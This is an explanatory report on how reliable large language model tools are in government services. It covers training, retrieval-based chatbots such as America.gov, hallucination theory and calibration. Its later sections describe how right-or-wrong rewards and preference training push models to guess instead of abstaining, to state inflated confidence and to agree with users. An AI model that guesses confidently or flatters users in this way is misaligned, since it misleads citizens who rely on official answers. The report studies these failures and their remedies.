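# The reliability of large language model tools in government

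## How language models are trained and how governments use them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Public bodies now use them to answer citizens' questions, summarise case files and policy papers, draft letters and search guidance for officials, partly because of staffing. *MÖVE*, a comparison of language models for German administration (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), reports that Germany's public service has roughly 5.4 million people, more than a million of whom are expected to retire by 2030.

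LLMs fail in ways that older government software did not, partly because of how developers make them. A programmer writes the rules in a conventional benefits calculator, so if the savings limit is wrong, someone can find the line and correct it. An LLM has no such line to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that these models learn from examples instead of hand-written instructions. Training stores what they learn by adjusting the network's "weights", which are the strengths of the connections between its nodes.

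### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers first pretrain a model on text from web pages, books, code and archives. They cut the text into tokens, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes as word-sized pieces. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists the amount of training text for three models of about eight billion weights each: roughly 15 trillion tokens for Apertus, 15.6 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (128,000 for Llama 3.1), and at each step it assigns a probability to each one.

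Suppose the training text contains the sentence "You must report a change in income within 14 days", and the model has so far received everything up to "within". Its probabilities for the next token might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.41 |
| 14 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.17 |
| one | 0.08 |
| all others together | 0.12 |

The text continues with "14", to which the model gave a probability of 0.22. The training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.22, or about 1.51. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. If the probability of "14" rises to 0.25, the penalty falls to 1.39. The program repeats this across the whole collection of text.

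The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, as text on a web forum might. To produce longer text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The penalty used in training does not measure whether a statement is true. In the example, "30" has the highest probability because 30-day limits are common in the training text, regardless of the limit at the reader's own benefits office. There is also a statistical argument that a model trained this way would make some false statements even if its training text contained no errors.

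Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model on prompts paired with good responses. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives a range of thousands to millions of pairs. The program adjusts the same weights to bring the model's output closer to the example responses. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook on this kind of training, that this stage teaches "form". The tuned model answers questions and keeps to the requested format.

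Good example answers are expensive to write, and a letter can be good in many ways. People find it easier to choose the better of two drafts, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that. Human raters compare pairs of outputs. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices and to give any piece of text a single score. The LLM then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the LLM's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes the aim as

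$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

Here *q* is a question from the training set *D*, *o* is an output that the model π with weights θ produces in reply, and *r(o)* is the reward for that output. Training increases the average reward. People tend to prefer the resulting model's answers, but this does not guarantee that the answers are correct.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same formula but gets *r* from a program instead of a reward model. The program checks the output, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running a test on a piece of code, so the training questions must have checkable answers. This training makes a model stronger at mathematics, programming and similar work. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) described RLVR as largely confined to formal settings, with limited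 carry-over to open-ended reasoning. In government, for example, a program can check a tax calculation but can hardly check whether a letter explains a refused claim clearly and fairly. Both kinds of reward also affect how readily a model guesses, how sure it sounds and how far it goes along with the user.

Developers usually follow this order, but not always. *Structure Over Scale* skipped the example answers and applied reinforcement learning directly to base models to isolate its effect. Public bodies seldom train models themselves. They buy or download a finished model, whose weights stay the same when benefit rates and deadlines change.

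### The tool around the model

So an agency builds a larger system around the model. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Evrópuvefur, a government-funded service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union (EU). The researchers tested it ahead of the referendum set for August 2026 on resuming talks on joining the EU. A program turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the closest matches among about 670 articles that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013. One of Google's Gemini models receives the question and the matching articles and writes an answer that cites them. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

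The researchers also ran a version that searched the open web, and put the same 287 questions to both. The web version answered far more often, but the five expert reviewers flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they examined (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the archive's articles much less often, and only for being out of date. When the archive had nothing suitable, the archive version gave no answer. Gemini wrote the answers in both versions, so the difference came from the sources it was given.

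A deployed tool also has instructions, a text that the operator places before every conversation to set the subject, tone and limits. Instructions influence a model's answers, but the model does not always follow them. When Einarsson and colleagues added a list of trusted websites to the instructions, the share of citations that went to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%.

Operators who want firmer limits add guardrails, which are separate checks that block unsuitable questions before the model answers, or unsuitable answers before the user sees them. Changing the instructions or guardrails can quickly alter what a chatbot will answer, as probably happened with America.gov, which the US federal government launched on 29 September 2026. On launch day, Associated Press reporters asked it about the 2020 presidential election and received an answer drawn from federal sources. While the launch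 event was still under way, the site began replying that it could not answer "political questions", as they reported in ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). They gave no cause, but retraining is a less likely explanation because it normally takes far longer than a speech.

A tool's interface determines what people can enter and what they see. America.gov accepts attachments and speech and shows links to its sources, according to *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026). *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the guidance for a similar British tool, advises users to clear old messages before starting a new topic to get more accurate answers.

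An official often reviews a model's output before it takes effect, an arrangement called human-in-the-loop. The protection this gives depends on how closely the official checks the output. The *International AI Safety Report* cites early evidence that using AI tools encourages people to trust their output without enough scrutiny.

### Three kinds of use

Who reads the output, and what they do with it, is the most useful way to sort government tools.

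- **Assistants for the public** reply to citizens directly, with no official in between. America.gov answers questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, as Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reports.
- **Aids for caseworkers and adjudicators** condense or search material for an official who then decides something about a particular person. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has tested tools that summarise asylum interviews.
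- **General office assistants** take notes, summarise and draft for staff of any kind. The US tax authority, the IRS, lists automatic meeting summaries among its uses of AI.

A tool can move from one kind of use to another. America.gov now only gives information, but its operators plan to let people complete forms, applications and renewals there by early 2027. A mistake could then end up directly in someone's application.

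Nobody has a reliable count of how many such tools exist. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS had 126 active uses of AI as of summer 2025, most of them still in development. That figure covers all kinds of AI, including systems that help select tax returns for audit, which need not use a language model. The inventory behind the figure is also incomplete. The IRS had not recorded the expected benefit for more than a quarter of the uses, and the inventory omitted several tools that officials described as helping to build criminal cases.

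### What can be wrong with an answer

A hypothetical winter heating grant is open to households with savings below $10,000. Anyone aged 70 or over qualifies with savings of up to $16,000. Claims must arrive by 31 March. A woman writes: "I am 72 and have $12,000 in savings. Can I get the grant?" The right answer is yes, if her claim arrives by 31 March.

| Term | Meaning | A failure on this question |
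|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agreement between the answer and the rules in force | "No, your savings must be below $10,000." |
| Hallucination | A plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or has no support in the source | "Yes. Attach form HG-4, signed by your doctor." No such form exists. |
| Omission | An error in which everything said is true but a condition, threshold or exception that matters is left out | "Yes, the limit at your age is $16,000." She claims in April and gets nothing. |
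| Abstention | Declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known | "I cannot help with that", although the rule is on the agency's own website. |
| Calibration | The match between how confident a model is and how often it is right | The tool writes "certainly" in reply to 100 such questions and is right on 70. |
| Consistency | Giving the same correct answer each time, to the same or equivalent wording | "Yes" today, and "no" tomorrow when she gives her year of birth instead of her age. |

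The terms overlap. A flat "no" is both inaccurate and a hallucination, because it is false and the tool presents it as fact. Definitions of hallucination also differ, which affects any count. The guidance for GOV.UK Chat reserves the word for false information that a tool provides confidently, while Dalerci and colleagues use it for plausible content without support. If the retrieved page leaves out the March deadline and the model supplies it correctly from its training, the answer is a hallucination only under Dalerci and colleagues' definition. The definition in the table covers both meanings.

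Omission is probably the hardest failure for the woman to notice. If she follows the link, she will find that the page supports every statement in the answer, and she would have to read all of it to find what is missing.

A tool may refuse a question that the guidance settles, or answer one that the guidance doesn't cover, such as whether money an applicant holds jointly with her daughter counts as savings. It may also refuse a question because its operator has deliberately blocked the whole subject, not because it lacks the knowledge to answer. America.gov, for example, refuses some requests for financial, tax or legal advice.

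Calibration, unlike the other terms, can only be judged across many answers. A tester collects answers that express the same degree of confidence and counts how many are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

Checking whether a model answers consistently also requires asking it the same question more than once. The day after America.gov's launch, Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users got answers to that question and others got refusals.

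### Why a public body's errors weigh differently

Citizens often have little choice but to use public information services, as Einarsson and colleagues observe. If a shop's chatbot is right 98 times in 100, the shop can refund the other two customers, and dissatisfied customers can shop elsewhere. A person with a question about her pension has only one pension office to ask. Governments may narrow the choice further. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* that the executive order accompanying the site's launch requires federal agencies to integrate many of their services with it.

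When someone has no alternative to the tool, both refusals and wrong answers do more harm. A tool that declines to answer whenever it is unsure protects the agency from giving bad advice, but unless it also refers the woman to someone who can help, she still does not know whether to claim.

Many decisions by public bodies also affect legal rights. Bad advice about a benefit can cost someone months of income, and a missed deadline can end the right to appeal, whereas bad advice from a shop usually costs only the price of a purchase. Businesses rely on official answers too, and Einarsson and colleagues recall that New York City's chatbot for businesses told firms to do things that were against the law. A bank that refuses an account or an insurer that rejects a claim can also do serious damage, and its customer may not find another easily. But people have no alternative provider when the state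 decides who may stay in the country, who owes tax and who receives support.

Public bodies must also treat like cases alike, whereas a firm may offer two customers different prices. If two people of the same age with the same savings ask about the heating grant and only one is told that she qualifies, the agency has treated them unequally, even if its tool is right on average. Human officials also make this mistake, so a fair comparison would be with the telephone line the tool relieves, including its queues and errors. The pattern of error may still differ, because a clerk who misremembers the savings limit misinforms only the people who reach that clerk, while a tool that retrieves an outdated page can give the same wrong limit to everyone over 70 who asks, until somebody notices.

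## Why training on text produces confident errors

A model can repeat a mistake from its training text, or a rule that has changed since the text was written. But it would make false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for base models, which have had only pretraining. In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

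### Writing statements and sorting them

The proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. A model that does badly at the easier task must also write false statements, and the proof gives a minimum rate at which it does so.

Every plausible statement on a subject belongs either to a set *V* of valid statements or to a set *E* of errors. If "The savings limit in Northtown is $10,000" is valid, the same sentence with $9,000 or $12,000 is an error. A base model gives each statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in *E*, which is how often it would produce a false one. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, because they expect that errors in the text would only raise the rate.

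*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture by Kalai, mentions two models that never err. One always outputs "I don't know", which makes it useless for predicting text. The other has learned the probabilities of the training text perfectly, which would take a prohibitive amount of text. Any correct lower bound on a model's error rate must allow for both.

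For the sorting task, half the test statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from *E*. Any base model can sort them. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Write err_iiv ("is it valid") for the share of test statements it sorts wrongly. Then

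$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Each kind of sorting mistake shows where the factor of two comes from. A false statement that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, at least twice as much. If the valid statements that the model rejects make up 10% of the training text, they make up 5% of the test. A well-calibrated model also gives about 10% of its own probability to statements it rejects. Nearly all of that goes to false statements, because there are only |*V*| valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.

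The last term, δ, measures calibration narrowly, as the gap between the total probability a model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text they make up. Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero because, if the model gave those statements too little total probability, scaling them all up would reduce the training penalty. A base model that never erred on a subject where sorting is hard would therefore have to be badly calibrated, which means doing the pretraining task less well.

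Suppose each true savings limit has 1,000 plausible wrong alternatives, the model sorts 10% of test statements wrongly, and δ is 0.01. Its error rate is then at least 0.2 − 0.001 − 0.01, or 18.9%.

The same inequality holds for questions and answers, with valid and wrong answers counted for each question. It gives no useful bound for a yes-or-no question such as "Can I get the grant?", which has only one wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for questions with a fixed set of choices, one correct answer and no option to abstain. For yes-or-no questions, this result shows that the error rate is at least the lowest sorting error that any model of the same type could achieve.

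### Facts that appear only once

Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts have no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's. Kalai and colleagues model such "arbitrary facts" by giving each question one right answer, picked at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question. For each question, the training text gives either that answer or "I don't know".

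They then need to estimate how many facts the training text misses, and for this they adapt a method of Alan Turing's. Suppose a benefits clerk reads 100 letters, and 20 of them each raise a problem that no other letter in the pile raises. About one in five of the next letters will probably raise a problem that is new to her. The singleton rate, sr, applies this to training text: it is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the total number *N* of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

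$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here min |*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The errors fall on facts the model has never seen. They need not fall on facts it has seen once, because it can memorise those, but the number of those facts gives an estimate of how many unseen facts to expect. The proof relies on the model having no information about the missing answers, so someone could pick them at random after training without changing the model.

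Now suppose the training text contains 10 million statements of local benefit rules from many countries. They cover 4 million different rules, a fifth of which (800,000) appear only once. The singleton rate is 800,000 divided by 10 million, or 8%. It would be 20% only if a fifth of the *statements* covered rules that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues' illustration, in which 20% of birthday facts appear once and the model errs on at least 20%, doesn't make this distinction clear, but their definition does. The two cases below assume 1,000 plausible wrong values for each rule and perfect calibration.

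| | A fifth of the rules appear once | A fifth of the statements are one-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that appear once | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Singleton rate | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| Deduction for the number of wrong values | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Deduction for the size of the sample | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Minimum error rate | 3.6% | 15.6% |

These rates apply to questions that arrive in the same proportions as in the training text, so a rule that people often discuss counts for more than an obscure one. The theorem is also weaker for small collections. For a single town with 10,000 statements, the deduction for sample size is 90 points, so the theorem gives no minimum. Turing's estimate is still very nearly right on average for small collections, but it can be far off for a particular one.

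Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the text does, and otherwise chooses among the possible values with equal probability. In the first case above, it would err at most 8.4% of the time. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the article's later version in *Nature*, includes a supplementary proof that this model is calibrated at every probability threshold, so better calibration alone would not remove its errors.

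The same model shows why such errors sound confident. When it guesses a savings limit, it states a single amount in the same words it uses for one it has memorised. It gives the guess a much lower probability (1 in 1,001) than the memorised amount, but the reader can't see these probabilities.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory. They trained simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time, and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased. The exact relationship varied a good deal between types of model, so the 50% figure cannot be applied to an LLM.

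In experiments with simple models and fine-tuned language models, deliberately repeating as little as 5% of the training examples worsened calibration and cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction in hallucination was statistically significant in only six of the eight set-ups. A developer who wants a model to remember official rules might therefore benefit from repeating them in the training text, although developers usually remove duplicates.

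### Benefit rules as facts to learn

Some administrative knowledge follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, such as that grants usually have savings limits, that older applicants often get a higher limit and that appeals have deadlines. But a model can't work out from these patterns whether one town's limit is $10,000 or $9,000. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, compares labelling pet photos as "cat" or "dog" with labelling them by the pet's birthday. More photos help a model tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to identify birthdays however many it sees.

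Applying the theorem to benefit rules is an inference, since nobody has measured singleton rates for them. It fits best for rules that appear in few places. For example, news stories, leaflets and forums may all repeat the ordinary savings limit for a heating grant, while the higher limit for people over 70 appears on only one official page. A small council's discretionary scheme may be described only on the council's own page.

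The theorem assumes that each question has a single fixed answer, which is not true of questions about thresholds that change every year. Suppose the training text gives a savings limit of $9,000 on 600 pages from 2023, $9,500 on 300 pages from 2024 and $10,000 on 100 pages from 2025. Every page was correct when published. If asked for the limit without a year, a base model that matches these proportions gives the current amount a probability of about 10%. The newest amount usually appears on the fewest pages because people have had the least time to copy it. Annual increases partly follow inflation, so a model might come within a few dollars of a limit it has never seen, but an applicant close to the limit needs the exact figure.

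Rules that differ between jurisdictions cause a related problem. The answer to "How long do I have to appeal?" may be 14 days in one region and 30 in the next. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis because nobody can tell from the question alone whether an answer is correct. A model still produces an answer, and it tends to favor the one that appears most often in its training text, so people in a small region are likely to get a large region's deadline. Naming the region helps only if the model has learned that region's rule.

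Finally, the training text ends at a cut-off date. If a limit changed the month after, the new figure appears nowhere in the text, while the old one may appear thousands of times. The singleton rate doesn't reflect this, because Turing's estimate assumes that new questions resemble the old ones. Kalai and colleagues treat a mismatch between training and use as a further source of error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a survey by Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), also lists decay over time among the causes of hallucination. The theorem's minimum is therefore probably too low for a model used long after its cut-off.

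More training text reduces some of these errors but not others. It does not necessarily lower the singleton rate, because a million extra local web pages also add new rules that appear only once.

| Error | Effect of more training text |
|---|---|
| Bad spelling or grammar in a letter | Largely removes it, because the rules of language repeat everywhere |
| A wrong figure for a rarely mentioned rule | Removes it only if the new text states that rule |
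| Last year's threshold | Helps if the new text is recent; more old pages make it worse |
| A rule that changed after the cut-off | No effect until the developer trains on later text |
| The wrong region's rule, when the user named no region | No effect, because the missing information is about the user |
| A false claim copied from the web | Can make it worse if the new text repeats the claim |

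### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to models that imitate text well. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim that no computable model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training. They define hallucination as any output that differs from the one correct output.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method from set theory. It numbers all the models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. In a second version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that number, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. A model therefore also cannot eliminate its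 errors by checking its own work.

The proof is sound, but it constructs the correct answers so that the models get them wrong. A benefits office does not set its savings limit that way. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem does not apply to a model that can draw on outside knowledge such as a database.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that infinitely many failures can still be extremely rare. If someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, infinitely many outcomes involve more than 20 tosses, but together they have a probability of less than one in a million. They prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes. Their proof uses a program that memorises questions and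 answers, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They also leave out questions whose correct answers change over time, so the result offers little reassurance about thresholds that change each year. It does show that hallucination in practice comes from the data and the training method, not from the limits of computation.

A system that may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" can avoid every false answer by always saying "I don't know", so what matters is how many questions it can answer correctly. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) proves that in some areas of mathematics, any computable system that answers every question the axioms settle will sometimes be wrong. This limit does not apply in areas where a program can decide every question, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Comparing an applicant's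 age and savings with fixed limits is simpler still. Rules that depend on a word like "reasonable" are different, because officials may disagree about the right answer.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. An agency could build something similar from a few hundred approved answers and refer all other questions to its telephone line. Such a tool would invent nothing, though someone would have to keep the answers up to date and many callers would still have to wait. I find this side more convincing for government, where many questions have a written answer.

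A more flexible model can abstain at the right moments only if it has some signal of its own uncertainty, and there is evidence that models have one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews research which found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It notes that this calibration lies in the model's internal probabilities, which the user does not see.

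Asking the same question several times gives another signal. A method called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. If ten answers all give a limit of $10,000, the entropy is zero. If they give five different amounts twice each, it is ln 5, or about 1.61, and the tool could abstain. Müller and colleagues note that such methods miss an error the model makes every time. A guess about an obscure local rule will probably vary between attempts, but last year's threshold, which appeared on hundreds of pages in the training data, may come out the same every time.

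Abstaining does reduce errors in practice, at a price. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The more cautious model made about a third as many errors and gave almost as many correct answers. A test that counts only correct answers would still rank it lower, which gives developers a reason to train models to guess. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo report a simpler experiment on the same test with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, and the system abstained unless the two answers agreed. Hallucinations fell for all four, but so did the share of correct answers.

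### From a base model to a deployed tool

A public body cannot use the theorem to estimate its chatbot's error rate. The minimum applies when questions occur in the same proportions as in the training text, and people who write to a pension office ask a different mix of questions. Deployed models have also had further training, which can make them less calibrated than the bound assumes. When this miscalibration, δ, is large, the formula gives no useful minimum, and the real error rate may be low or high.

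If the tool looks up the current page on heating grants and gives it to the model, the model can read the savings limit instead of relying on having memorised an arbitrary fact. The singleton rate of the training text is then no longer a guide to the model's errors. Kalai and colleagues caution that search does not help when it fails to find a clear answer, or when the model makes a mistake of its own, such as miscounting. How often that happens depends on the documents and the search system, which the theorem does not describe.

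Omissions are also not errors under the theorem. A true statement with a missing condition counts as valid, so an answer about the heating grant that leaves out the deadline does not add to the error rate.

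## What reinforcement learning does to guessing, confidence and agreement

The minimum error rate for base models follows from how closely they imitate text. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards whatever the developer chooses to score, so a model's errors after this stage depend largely on the scoring. Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, and rewarding the answers raters prefer can encourage the model to agree with the user.

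### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

For a single question *q*, the RL objective adds up the rewards of all possible outputs *o*, each weighted by how often the model produces it:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{o} \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, r(o)$$

In RLVR, *r* is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so *J* is the probability of a correct answer. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* on average. Guessing therefore earns more on average than abstaining unless *p* is zero, in which case both earn 0.

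Many RLVR experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question about the savings limit for the heating grant. In the last column, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

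| Reply | Number | Result with rewards of 1 and 0 | Result with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct limit | 2 | +1.73 | +1.46 |
| Wrong limit | 5 | −0.58 | −0.76 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | −0.58 | +0.90 |

With the ordinary reward, training discourages abstaining exactly as much as giving a wrong limit. If all eight replies earn 0, each reward equals the average, so the algorithm leaves the model unchanged. Training therefore doesn't encourage the model to abstain, even on questions it never answers correctly.

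### Setting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty that depends on a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected reward for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it does better to abstain. At 80% confidence it would score 0.2 on average and should answer.

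The right confidence threshold depends on the harm an error does. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contrasts an invented acronym with a hallucinated capacity limit for an elevator. A wrong "no" about the heating grant can cost a household the money, while a referral to the telephone line makes it wait. Questions about the grant therefore justify a higher threshold than questions about where to find a form.

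Most tests of language models apply no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but under its scoring guide an abstention may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers use scores like these to choose their data, algorithms and models, so the tests can encourage guessing even when the training reward doesn't.

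The proposed remedy is an "open-rubric" test, which states the scoring in the question itself. The scoring might be 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error. This creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for errors. Under either scheme, a model that is 60% confident scores higher by abstaining. Developers can add such instructions to existing benchmarks.

The *Nature* article tried this with the same four models and the same precaution of answering twice and comparing the answers. That precaution reduced both hallucinations and correct answers on SimpleQA. The scores below are averages over 4,326 questions, first without the precaution and then with it.

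| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Stated: no penalty | Stated: penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would lose points on an ordinary accuracy test by having the system abstain when its two answers disagree. Every model gains on the open-rubric tests, but the small gains without a penalty come from a different method, in which the system picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

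Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. An agency that tells its tool to "answer only if you are 90% sure" should therefore not expect 90% of the answers to be right. The article also concedes that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to real use.

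### What RLVR does to confidence

Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. One reason is that a right-or-wrong reward favors committing to a single answer. Suppose a model is asked about a deadline and gives well-calibrated probabilities of 60% to "14 days" and 40% to "30 days". If it answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always answers "14 days", it is right 60% of the time. Training pushes it towards always answering "14 days", although it has learned nothing more about the deadline.

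This also makes semantic entropy less useful as a warning sign, because ten attempts that once gave a mixture of answers may now all agree. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested a model with standard RLVR training on medical diagnosis. They sampled three answers at a time, and only 62% of the answers in a set were distinct. They then trained a model to list three candidates in one reply. All of its candidates were distinct and more of them were correct, but its first choice was right less often (42% against 50%). A list might suit an ambiguous question, such as one about appeals from someone who hasn't named her region.

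In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence that models state in words. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. For a third of the questions, they had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they had removed both. A government chatbot has a similar problem when its search misses the right page.

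They used expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model claims 90% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time, its error is 0.30. The last two columns give averages for six other tests that the models had not trained on.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
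|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model was already overconfident. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reduced its calibration error on the trained task, where accuracy rose sharply, but increased it on the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed. The resulting errors, 0.37 on the trained task and 0.46 on the other tests, are what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence on every question (1 − 0.63 = 0.37, and 1 − 0.539 = 0.46). After RLVR, the model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, the training never required the model to state its confidence, so there was no reason to expect it to improve at this.

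The results in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also depend on the measure. They trained a different small model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics. The probability it gave to its own outputs, a common measure of confidence, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on competition problems. Across five mathematics tests, a score that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when based on these probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when based on the confidence the model stated in words. Overall calibration error fell with both ways of measuring confidence because accuracy had improved.

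RLVR leaves models far too confident, though it does not make every measure of calibration worse. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that it harms calibration most on questions outside the training material. These probably include questions about local benefit rules, since RLVR has mostly been used for mathematics and code.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

RLCR, the third row in the table above, stands for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer *y* and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and the reward compares *y* with the correct answer *y*\*:

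$$R_{\text{RLCR}} = \mathbb{1}_{y \equiv y^*} - \left(q - \mathbb{1}_{y \equiv y^*}\right)^2$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The squared part is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions such as a 70% chance of rain. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when the stated confidence equals *p*, and the first grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right. The model therefore earns most by giving its best answer and an accurate confidence. At *p* = 0.6, it earns 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 100%.

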